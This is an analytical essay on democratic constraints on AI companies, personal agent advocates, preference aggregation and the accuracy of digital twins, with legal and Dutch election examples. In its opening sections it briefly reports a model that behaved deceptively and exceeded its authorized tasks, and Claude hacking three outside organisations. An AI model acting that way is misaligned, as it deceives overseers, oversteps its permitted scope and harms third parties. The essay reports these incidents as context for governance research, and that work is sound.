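# Democratic constraints on concentrated AI power: personal agents, preference aggregation and auditable governance

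## The case for democratic constraints on AI power, and the proposal in outline

A few companies and governments decide how to build and use the most capable AI systems. AI power is concentrated when so few people control advanced AI that those it affects cannot check that control. One family of proposals for checking it would give each person an AI agent, an AI system that plans and acts toward a goal with limited human input. These agents would speak, bargain or vote for the people they represent. Such a scheme also needs a way to combine what millions of agents report, a way to ensure the result influences decisions, and records that outsiders can inspect.

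On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, held back its next model, a decision that gives an idea of the power in question. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that training would start at least six weeks late and that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and set itself a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model in research on later ones. Its chief executive called the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

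Many people will think this a good decision, but Anthropic chose the standard, judged its own progress against it, set the length of the delay and kept the right to change its mind. Investors could at least respond, and the shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. On 19 November, the day of the company's stock market debut, more than 100 people had stood outside its San Francisco headquarters calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Nolan reports that Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model can help build the next, and that Anthropic will try 14 days. Neither the protesters, who wanted a ban rather than a 14-day wait, nor anyone who thought six weeks of delay far too long had a way to change what Anthropic decided.

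OpenAI had made a similar choice two months earlier, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had meant to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, describes tests run by OpenAI in which the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes a statement from OpenAI's head of safety systems that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which OpenAI had set itself.

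Some people with a stake in such decisions never dealt with either firm. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the year's incidents, including one in which Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three outside organisations.

*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei asks for a law with mandatory testing, audits and outside evaluators inside the companies. thezvi likes the idea of independently audited risk reports but asks who would audit them and who would decide whether they were good enough. Legislation is the ordinary democratic route, and it depends on voters having some power over lawmakers.

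### Siddarth's argument

Divya Siddarth, who runs the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI, doubts that this hold is secure. In *AI + Democracy* (Siddarth, 2025), a short talk posted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI on a page dated 1 December 2025, she starts from the two ways people have power now. They vote, and they take part in markets where nobody dominates them and they know enough for their choices to matter. Both channels can decay through rigged elections, misinformation or sellers who know far more than buyers. Both can also stay healthy while the important decisions move elsewhere, so that having a voice in either channel no longer matters. Siddarth works mostly on decay because she expects it to lead to the other outcome anyway.

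There is evidence that elections are a weak starting point for restraining AI companies. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, cites democracy ratings from the V-Dem project showing that the level of democracy enjoyed by the average person in 2024 was back to where it was in 1985. It also counts 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, the first time in twenty years that autocracies have outnumbered democracies. The decline began well before today's AI systems, and these figures don't show that AI caused it.

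The Anthropic case looks more like decisions being made outside democratic institutions than like those institutions decaying. Nobody rigged anything, but the date of a training run was never put to a vote. Car makers also choose their launch dates without a vote, but they do so under safety rules that legislatures wrote. The stakes differ too. Amodei thinks the chance of AI-assisted cyberattacks, of biological weapons and of losing control of a model depends heavily on what developers choose to do.

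Siddarth gives democracy three functions. It gives people who want incompatible things a fair way to decide what to do. It brings in information that no centre of power could collect by itself, which extends to politics the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument for markets over central planning. It also constrains concentrated power. She suspects this last function matters most, but it is hard to argue for. Concentrated power is fast and efficient, and people often realise they needed a check on it only after it has done something they object to, when it is too late to impose one. The check therefore has to be in place before anyone can point to the abuse it would prevent. Siddarth admits that we don't know how strong it should be or what form it should take.

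People who come to her about AI and democracy mostly want to discuss public input, meaning views gathered from the public that the decision-maker is free to ignore. She thinks it works well for reconciling values and for gathering information. Her organisation asked people in seventy countries about relationships between humans and AI. It found that 43% would use AI for emotional support and 25% accept romantic relationships with it, while religious respondents were strongly opposed. She concludes that different places should be able to have different policies. As an example of gathering information, she mentions India, where the law restricts ultrasound scans because some parents abort girls. She says language models now make it easy to get round that law, though she offers no figures on how often this happens. Still, developers will miss this kind of problem if they do all their testing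 in one small part of the world.

She complains that public input rarely gives people leverage. People have leverage when they can make a decision-maker worse off for ignoring them, by vote, law, exit or refusal. Her organisation ran its exercises voluntarily, and they bound nobody. If Anthropic had surveyed ten million people about its waiting period, it would have known much more about what they wanted, but it could still have picked 14 days.

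This may slightly understate outside pressure. Part of Amodei's case for Anthropic is that good practices spread through recruitment. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says that rivals become much more interested in a practice once a few candidates have done so. If he is right, AI companies do respond to pressure from outsiders. But these outsiders are engineers with leverage because several companies want to hire them, while most of the public has nothing to withhold that a developer would miss.

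Siddarth suggests personal agents, AI agents that each act for one person, the principal, regardless of who controls the agent. She calls them "democratic infrastructure", though she places them on the market side of her argument. She argues that if automated systems are going to make decisions about people, in an information environment full of adversaries, then people need representatives that help them choose, negotiate and exit. A personal agent might compare AI services, negotiate what a company may do with its principal's data, and switch providers if the terms are bad. Agents would need to coordinate to constrain a company, because one customer leaving would not be enough, but a million agents leaving in the same week might be.

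She wants more work on coordination, especially because interactions between agents will multiply much faster than the agents themselves. She also wants tests, covering people in many countries, of fidelity, which is how closely an agent's statements and choices match those its principal would have made. The system must also be auditable with an amount of effort that people will really make, since she has learned from long experience that they don't love participating. The written summary of the talk adds "scalable preference aggregation", which the talk never describes.

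The proposal comes in the last few minutes of the talk and is more a research agenda than a design. It also has a gap, because only customers gain leverage from being able to leave a provider. The three organisations that Claude hacked could not have protected themselves by changing their AI provider, and neither can anyone else who bears the risk without buying the product. Their leverage has to come through votes and law, so their agents would need to represent them in politics as well as in the market.

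### Earlier software representatives

The political version of the idea predates language models. Cabri, Ferrari and Leonardi (2005), in *A role-based mobile-agent approach to support e-democracy*, wanted to make it easier for programmers to build tools for citizens. Their mobile agents, programs that can move from one computer to another, would play roles in applications for activities such as attending a convention or voting for a candidate. Hilbert (2007), in *Digital Processes and Democratic Theory*, discussed several models of democracy for the information society, including "pushbutton" democracy and "deliberationware democracy". In 2019 César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", which gives each citizen a digital twin, a software model of that person that takes part in politics on their behalf.

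In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) trace their work back through these three proposals and say that limited technology had prevented any major test of them. Even the newer twins held little information about each person. According to Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, a 2024 version by Hidalgo and two co-authors represented each person by a short list of demographic characteristics and choices between pairs of policies. Its designers nevertheless envisioned many agents, each controlled by its own human. They rejected the alternative of a single AI politician that listens to everyone, which would be one more concentration of power.

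An agent built on a language model can do more between receiving a preference and casting a vote than repeat a stored list of choices. It can ask its principal for reasons, read a bill written since they last spoke, and answer an objection in ordinary prose. Lavi imagines every citizen having an agent that votes on all legislation, with the citizen deciding how much freedom to give it and when to step in. Anthis and colleagues are more cautious and want agents to amplify human input without replacing it. All eight list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, so some of the most direct research on the idea comes from inside a company that the idea is meant to constrain.

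### One citizen's view, from interview to audit

Suppose a legislature wants to set how long a developer must wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Ruth, a hospital pharmacist, has a view on this. She and the legislature are invented, but the interview and discussion follow the design that Anthis and colleagues tested.

Ruth's agent interviews her before she has heard what anyone else thinks, to reduce the risk of groupthink. She wants a 90-day wait because her hospital needs time to patch its computers, but she would accept less if independent testers had finished their work. Ruth is the agent's principal. The agent is a platform agent if it came with her phone and the company that controls it has shaped it to suit the company's own interests. That company may well sell AI models and prefer a short wait. The agent is an agent advocate if Ruth controls it and it is loyal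 to her alone.

Ruth goes to work, and her agent joins a discussion with other people's agents. Each sends one message per round under an alias, and a separate drafting agent revises the proposed rule as the discussion proceeds. This is AI-delegated deliberation, in which agents take part for people who are absent. In AI-mediated deliberation, Ruth would argue for herself, and AI would only summarise or draft. Another agent offers 60 days with compulsory testing, and Ruth's accepts. That decision was faithful if Ruth would have accepted the same offer after hearing the same arguments. Fidelity is hard to measure in large part because she wasn't there to hear them.

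The next step is preference aggregation, which is any procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective result. Suppose there are only five agents, and they settle on 0, 14, 60, 90 and 365 days. The median is 60 days and the mean is about 106, so the choice of rule changes the outcome by about 46 days even if nobody's preference changes. Neither number includes the condition about testing that Ruth's agent set when it gave way. Methods that combine written opinions are more likely to keep it.

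The legislature picks the median, and the answer is 60 days. If lawmakers can ignore that number, the exercise is just an elaborate form of public input. The result constrains someone only if ignoring it has consequences. A statute might, for example, oblige the regulator either to adopt the result or to defend a different figure in court. Lavi regards this as the most pressing worry about the one-bot-per-citizen model, since somebody with central power would have to set the system up and then step aside, and people who seek power seldom do. The only reply offered is a kind of Pascal's wager, that building the system gives it a slight chance of adoption when it would otherwise have none. That is a reason to build the system, but it gives a developer or a government no reason to submit to it.

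Ruth reads about the 60 days in the news and remembers saying 90. She needs an audit, a check of records by someone other than the party who acted, good enough to find errors and assign responsibility. The records would have to cover her interview, the agent's instructions, its messages, the number it reported and the count. An auditor could then work out whether the agent conceded too easily, whether its maker had told it to, or whether the counting office wrote down the wrong figure. Ruth may be willing to give this ten minutes, so someone else has to do most of the checking beforehand. The same records reveal her politics, which a paper ballot keeps secret, and Lavi lists the loss of voter anonymity among the model's dangers.

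Somebody then has to deal with Ruth's complaint. Governance capacity is the number and difficulty of cases an institution can review, decide and correct in a given time. If forty thousand other people have also complained about a number they don't recognise, an office with thirty staff will not reach hers before the 60 days are up.

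## Who controls a personal agent

If Ruth's agent gave up 30 of her 90 days too easily, the reason may be who controls it. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect large companies to control most people's agents unless researchers and governments intervene. They place platform agents and agent advocates at two ends of a continuum, so a real product may have some features of each.

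Kapoor and colleagues first classify intermediaries in general along three dimensions. An intermediary can be a representative, who acts for one side as a lawyer should, or a go-between, who carries offers between the sides as a matchmaker does. It can serve the people it acts for, or it can serve itself or a third party and keep much of the value of the deal. And it can pass messages along unchanged or determine what the parties can do to each other. They call the latter kind "constitutive", and they class today's platforms as constitutive, self-interested go-betweens.

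Suppose Ruth wants to buy a blood pressure monitor. An online marketplace stands between her and the sellers, charges sellers for prominent positions, and decides which of them she sees and whether she can contact them off the site. If the marketplace also controls her agent, it picks the monitor too. An agent advocate would act only for her, take nothing from the sellers, and check other sites for a better price. It would still need someone else's search or matching service to find the sellers, but it could watch that service for tricks more patiently than Ruth can.

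The same dimensions apply to the waiting period, though less neatly. A representative would press for Ruth's 90 days, while a go-between would look for a number that she and the developers could both accept. A legislature needs go-betweens, and they are fine as long as Ruth also has a representative. The problem arises when the agent that should represent her serves a company that sells AI models. That company could exclude her preference for 90 days without falsifying her answer, by having the agent ask her to choose between 14, 30 and 60 days before any preferences are counted.

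### The harms of platform agents

Kapoor and colleagues expect four harms, each an extension of something platforms already do. One is surveillance. Today's recommendation systems predict behaviour using data from billions of people, but they usually have little effect on any one person, as the very low click rates on targeted advertisements suggest. An agent that had handled Ruth's mail and shopping for years would know her more as a close friend does, and its owner could use that knowledge to find what influences her in particular.

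Platforms also design the markets they run. People can still sometimes bypass them, for instance by arranging a second stay directly with an Airbnb host. Once agents do the buying, people will check less themselves, and the agent's owner can favour its own products or those of sellers who pay. A current dispute suggests how hard this is to detect. Digiday's *Amazon’s auction trial puts agentic advertising’s trust problem in focus* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission and 22 state attorneys general accuse Amazon of adding undisclosed minimum prices to its advertising auctions. Amazon described these as a form of second-price auction, in which competing bids generally set what the winner pays. The regulators allege that the minimums amounted to surcharges of up to 50% on ordinary days and 250% during big sales, and brought in an extra $87 million in the 2022 holiday season. Amazon disputes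 the allegations, and the case continues. The advertisers could see what they paid but not how Amazon calculated it, and many of them watch their spending much more closely than a shopper would watch an agent.

Lock-in is also part of market design. A company can build its agents to work best with one another, and an agent that has learned about someone for years is hard to replace. That weakens Siddarth's argument that exit gives leverage, because a million agents can't leave a company that controls them.

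Steering attention matters more for politics. People now get their news from several places, so they come across some variety without looking for it. An agent that reads for them chooses what they see and how to phrase it, and it can show approval or disapproval of their tastes as they talk. Over time this could change what Ruth wants. Her agent might then report her new preference accurately, and a test that compared its report with her own answer would not detect the agent's influence.

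The remaining harm is private rule-making. Platforms already decide what people may post and enforce those decisions after the fact. A company that provides an agent can build its rules into the agent, so that the forbidden action never happens. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the techniques developers use to align models with rules don't withstand determined attackers but constrain most ordinary users well enough. A company could use these techniques to stop its agents from helping to organise a boycott against it, and few customers would know how to get round the restriction.

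Kapoor and colleagues base these predictions on incentives. They ran no experiment and can't say how large any of these harms would be.

Their reasons for thinking that platform agents are the default are mostly commercial. Platform companies already have the users and the records of everyday work that help train better agents. They have spent billions on models and want a return. They can buy small competitors or undercut them. I think the most persuasive reason is that the challengers mostly want to take the incumbents' place, so a change of leader could leave the structure unchanged.

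Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service*, reach a similar conclusion on more technical grounds. They argue that a more capable model only serves the platform's goals more effectively, and they propose a user-owned agent that keeps private information on the user's device and uses the cloud when necessary. Some of them work at Huawei, which sells phones. Storing information about a person's whole life on one device gives considerable power to whoever controls the device's software, so a claim that an agent is user-owned needs to be checked against who controls that software too.

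### Models, computing and data

An agent advocate needs a model to run on. A small company could build one on a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the supplier might change its terms or launch a competing agent. Kapoor and colleagues therefore think that agent advocates probably need open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In 2025 they judged the supply of such models healthier than ever, and named Meta, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leaders. But Meta, Google and Alibaba are platform companies, whose licences would probably forbid agents that draw revenue away from them, and DeepSeek and Alibaba must follow the Chinese Communist Party's rules. Meta has since launched a personal agent, Muse, which gives it a direct reason to oppose independent ones.

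Capability is a separate problem. AI2, a nonprofit that publishes its models, data and code, was behind the companies when Kapoor and colleagues wrote. How much a lag matters depends on the task. Ruth's agent could probably summarise a bill using a year-old model, but it might do badly negotiating over her data with a company's agent that uses a newer one. For negotiation, how much worse a deal the weaker agent gets is more informative than the gap on general benchmarks.

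Kapoor and colleagues want democracies to fund public models as a complement to private ones. They note that people who call for a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, mostly want to help states understand advanced AI and share its benefits. Kapoor and colleagues add the purpose of protecting against corporate or political control. Public funding does this better for models than for computing, because a government can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, but it can raise the price of its computers or cut off someone's access. Since Kapoor and colleagues doubt that effective agents will run on people's own devices for some time, affordable computing may be harder to secure than models, especially for agents meant to put pressure on the government paying for that computing.

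They also ask for open protocols, so that agents from different makers can deal with each other, and for data portability, so that people can take their information to a new provider. Portability may work better for agents than it has for older services, because a new agent can read years of exported conversations, whereas an exported list of friends is not much use on a network the friends haven't joined. But the export would have to include the conversations, not only the name, address and settings that would be easiest for a company to hand over.

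### Whether an agent may enter a platform that objects

None of this helps if platforms can block the agent. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that competition regulators could forbid platforms from blocking agents' access to the pages people use, and perhaps require them to offer authorised agents an API, an interface for software. They compare this to net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In the United States, a lawsuit has become the main test of whether platforms may block agents.

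Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can log into a user's shopping account and place orders. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", a line of text that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and California's equivalent. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's reply that Amazon objected because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with".

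Amazon won the first ruling against Perplexity. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the law by continuing to access Amazon's systems after Amazon told it to stop. She barred Perplexity's agents from those systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order during the appeal and threw it out on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges considered the user to be the one accessing Amazon's computers when the assistant acted on the user's behalf. Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full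 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September, and quotes Judge Milan Smith as saying that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

Civil liberties groups had supported Perplexity. Mozilla and EleutherAI were among the signatories of EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a separate brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

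The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under anti-hacking law. It did not order Amazon to let any agent in, and The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* suggested that companies might turn to their terms of service instead. Amazon did so in September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that people who sent Meta's Muse to shop there began to see a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, and both moves relied on contract law. The appeals court's reasoning could hurt users here, because if Ruth is the one who enters the store, she may also be the one who breaks its conditions.

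Amazon's position has some merit. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, while Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or payment details. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want agents to carry credentials that make someone answerable for what the agents do. But an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, as Perplexity evidently understood. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would therefore also have to require platforms to admit them.

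Amazon's case against Perplexity is still going. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December she narrowed the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

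Even a complete win for Perplexity would not favour agent advocates over platform agents, because Meta could use the same right of entry for Muse. Comet itself also falls short of the agent advocate ideal. According to the court's description, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on how to navigate the store. In law the user enters Amazon, but Perplexity runs the servers that determine where the assistant clicks.

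Websites can also block agents unintentionally. Hartholt (2026), in *Gemeenten blokkeren ChatGPT zonder dat zelf te weten*, reports that AI-Checker.nl checked all 342 Dutch municipalities and found that dozens had blocked assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity without knowing it, mostly because of security settings at their website suppliers. A rule aimed at dominant platforms would not cover these cases, even though a council's website is where an agent would look before advising someone on a local question.

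### Chatbots that give voting advice

Some of the closest evidence of how commercial assistants behave in a political role also comes from the Netherlands. Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four well-known chatbots with two established online voting tools, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots ranked either the PVV, Geert Wilders' far-right party, or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80%.

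Those percentages alone don't prove much, because the right share depends on which views the testers entered. TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog* reports a more damaging result. The chatbots almost never mentioned some parties, such as the centre-right CDA, even when the user's input exactly matched their positions. The CDA was one of the parties closing in on the PVV in the polls, so obscurity is a poor explanation for its absence. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) lists BBB, SGP and DENK as practically invisible too.

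The authority ran another test before the municipal elections of March 2026, with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral. The chatbots named a local party in 1% of the cases where they gave a first choice, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP*. Local parties had won 36% of the vote at the previous elections. The two figures need not match, because the test users need not resemble the electorate, but sampling is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies* reports that the chatbots withheld advice in only 7% of requests.

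The authority suspects that the training data contain less about local parties, and that the information is often thin or out of date. It does not accuse the companies of rigging anything. These gaps are a problem for Kapoor and colleagues, because an agent advocate built on one of these models, or on an open model with similar training data, could be loyal to Ruth and still overlook the party that agrees with her. If millions of agents made the same mistake, adding up their votes would not cancel it out.

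A small independent provider did no better. Keus.nl, an AI voting aid that people consulted 70,000 times, shut down before the municipal elections. Joop's *Volgens AI vormen D66 en GL een partij* reports that the tool asked voters in Gouda, which lies inland, about dune management, directed some of them to a party that didn't exist, and wrongly treated the liberal VVD as a religious party.

The authority wants chatbot makers to prevent their systems from giving any voting advice. According to Security Management's *AP waarschuwt*, this is because chatbots weren't designed as voting aids and nobody can verify the data behind their answers. The authority still accepts that chatbots can help people summarise and compare party programmes. These tests don't settle how a personal agent would perform, because the chatbots had only a stranger's answers to a few questions, while a personal agent would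 have interviewed its principal. But an agent that votes on bills also has to match a person's views to the options on offer, which the chatbots failed to do.

### Objections and replies

Kapoor and colleagues consider the objection that people will prefer platform agents. Platforms have more data, computing power and engineers, and hundreds of millions of people already use their chatbots although alternatives exist. Kapoor and colleagues reply that even some harm from platform agents justifies moving as far towards advocates as is feasible. This is a reason to want advocates, but it doesn't show that people would choose them. A ban might address the objection, and the paper mentions that regulators could prohibit large platforms from controlling agents in sensitive settings such as banking and healthcare. Voting would be an obvious addition.

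They concede that nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty. The comparison with platform agents still supports their case, because those agents run on the same imperfect technology and also have a conflict of interest. But the Dutch tests found a strong lean where nobody had alleged a motive, so removing the company's interest removes only one source of bias.

The companies that build advocates may also become platforms, since they face the same incentives. Perplexity says it is fighting for "the right of internet users to choose whatever AI they want". On 27 November 2026 two Californian users filed a proposed class action against it. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* reports their allegation that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited after they had switched off access to their browsing history. Kim (2026) describes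 the same complaint in *Perplexity AI Misled Comet Users On Privacy, Suit Says*. No court has ruled on the complaint, which doesn't establish that Perplexity used the data for profiles or advertising. Still, an ordinary user could not easily have told whether the switch worked. Kapoor and colleagues answer this objection by pointing back to their remedies, which would limit the damage by making it easier to leave but wouldn't stop the companies from becoming platforms. A lawyer's loyalty rests partly on duties that a client can enforce, and a certificate of loyalty for agents would need similar enforceable duties behind it.

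Their reply about the frequent failure of earlier attempts to decentralise the internet is better. They say that agents can get round network effects, the advantage a service gains from having everyone on it already. A shopping agent is useful to its first customer, unlike a new social network, which is useless until one's friends join. One start-up got its assistant, Comet, into Amazon's store without Amazon's help, which supports their argument. Collective bargaining still depends on network effects, because an agent can't threaten to leave along with a million others unless those others take part.

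Kapoor and colleagues also call agent advocates, given suitable safeguards, a "pareto improvement" on the default, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. This can't be literally true, because platforms would lose revenue, which is why they are expected to resist. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that advocates may embolden people who want to use agents for fraud or cybercrime. The weaker claim that most users would be better off is easier to defend.

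Even loyal agents may be unequal. Someone who can pay for a stronger model and more computing power could get better terms in every negotiation, and the model an agent runs on can also affect its influence in a deliberation. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that users might tell their agents to transact only with equally capable agents, perhaps through clearinghouses that enforce this. That could work when Ruth buys a blood pressure monitor, since she can go to another seller, but it does not work for the waiting period, because that rule will bind her whichever agents helped write it. A political scheme would need to give everyone an agent of roughly the same quality or limit what the better ones can do, and whoever enforced that would gain some control over all the agents.

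## How an agent learns a person's views, and how faithfully it represents them

A loyal agent running on the best available model can still misrepresent Ruth, because it often has to guess her views. She talked to it once about waiting periods, and it may have to vote on forty other bills this year. To vote on those, it needs evidence about her views, a record of that evidence, a way to infer her opinion on new issues from the record, and a rule for when to stop guessing and ask her.

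### From an interview to a prediction

Researchers have built agents from interviews, survey answers and people's past writing. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) used interviews with more than 1,000 people. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used answers to 500 survey questions, which took each person almost two and a half hours. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) gave agents what a person had written in other debates, which helped much more than a demographic profile did.

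Siddarth's Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) wants an agent to learn a person's preferences, goals and values. Preferences are what someone likes or dislikes in the near term. Goals are what they are trying to achieve in a given context, and values are the principles they want respected along the way. Ruth's preference is for a 90-day waiting period. Her goal is to give her hospital time to patch its computers, and her condition about independent testers may reflect a value, that companies shouldn't assess their own work. Suppose the legislature drops the waiting period and proposes a duty to warn hospitals before each release. An agent that stored only "90 days" would have no basis for predicting her vote, but one that had also stored her goal could infer why she might vote yes.

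CIP also argues that error grows with the number of trade-offs an issue involves. Someone choosing an electric car may weigh only price against battery range, but a view on the climate law that subsidises the car involves household costs, air quality, fairness and more. CIP has not measured this effect, but rough arithmetic shows why it is plausible. An agent that judges each trade-off correctly 95% of the time will get eight of them all right only 66% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. It would vote correctly more often than that, because not every mistake would change its vote.

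The agent then has to store what it learned. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where each agent interviews its user and writes a free-text memory of whatever it judges worth keeping, which the user can edit. A short record may be enough, because Peng and colleagues found no significant difference between agents given a person's full answers, about 128,000 characters, and agents given a summary a tenth as long. Ruth could read and correct the summary in a quarter of an hour, but she would be unlikely to finish the full record.

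To predict an answer, a developer can put the record into the model's prompt or fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of people's choices). Fine-tuning may improve accuracy on familiar topics but reduce it on unfamiliar ones, which is a drawback for an agent that has to vote on any topic that comes up.

The simplest rule is for the agent to ask the person when the model's confidence in its answer is low. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), an agent filled in surveys for a crowd worker only when the model gave its chosen answer a probability above 75%. It answered 51.1% of the questions and left the rest to the worker. Those answers still differed from the worker's own by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. That is close enough for some market research, but one point can separate mild support from indifference.

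Confidence also doesn't measure the stakes. CIP wants an agent to come back to its principal when a decision is ambiguous or when a lot depends on it, and a model can be very confident about a decision that its principal would never delegate. Low and colleagues let an agent join a discussion only if it judges its memory sufficient. Afterwards, another model rates the agent's recent actions for the risk of misrepresentation, and the user gets a weekly email about the riskiest one. But the rating model compares each action with the stored memory, so it can't detect anything the agent failed to record.

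### Predicting a group

People use "accurate" to mean at least three different things. An agent might predict how a group's answers divide, predict what one person will answer, or produce the collective outcome that the person would have produced by taking part.

CIP's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* tests how well a model predicts the survey answers of a demographic group. The evaluator gives the model a demographic profile, such as urban American women aged 18 to 25, and that group's real answers to some questions. The model then predicts what percentage of the group chose each answer to another question, and the evaluator compares the prediction with the results of Global Dialogues, CIP's international survey. CIP gives no scores in its announcement. It says the benchmark would help users trust a model as a proxy for their own interests, but this claims too much, because a model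 could correctly predict that exactly half of Ruth's demographic group wants a 90-day wait without being able to predict whether Ruth wants one.

Predictions of how groups answer can score well largely because groups within a country tend to answer alike. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error as the total variation distance between predicted and real answers, which is the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for the two to match. On held-out questions, its specialised system had an error of 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model using demographics and 5.6% for assuming that every group answers like the country as a whole. Most of the system's apparent accuracy therefore came from the similarity between groups. On a separate set of new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 with a few examples in its prompt had an error of 3.3%,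 compared with 4.7% for the specialised system.

### Predicting a person

In an early test on policy choices, 267 volunteers in Brazil chose between pairs of proposals from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro during the 2022 presidential election. They made 8,719 choices among 67 proposals. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, fine-tuned language models on the choices of half the volunteers to predict those of the other half. The best model was right 76.7% of the time and the other three about 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A later version of the paper added a harder baseline, which assumes that people always pick the proposals of the candidate on their own side. The models tended to beat this too, so they had learned something beyond party lines.

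However, the models knew only the test volunteers' characteristics, such as age, education and political orientation, and had seen none of their choices, so they were predicting what a person of that type would choose. The later version reports retest reliability of 95.4%, but this figure is for the volunteers' combined preferences and is weak evidence of how consistent any one of them was.

The method was more useful for filling gaps in a sample. Gudiño and colleagues found that the choices of a random 5% of the volunteers explained about 30% of the variation in how often each proposal won among all 267 volunteers. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

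*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* tested agents built from interviews against the individuals they represent. The agents scored 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, but this score is the agent's accuracy divided by how consistently people repeat their own answers when they retake the survey. If people repeat themselves 80% of the time, a score of 85% means that the agent matches them 68% of the time. Correcting for people's inconsistency is fair, since no agent can predict random variation in their answers, but an agent casting real votes with that accuracy would still get 32% of them wrong.

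Accuracy also varies widely between questions. Agents built on GPT-4o were 70% accurate on whether the country spends too much, too little or the right amount on health, but 33% accurate on the same question about space exploration, which is no better than guessing among the three answers. The relative scores imply that people repeated their own answers about equally often on both questions (roughly 77% and 73%), so inconsistent respondents don't explain the gap.

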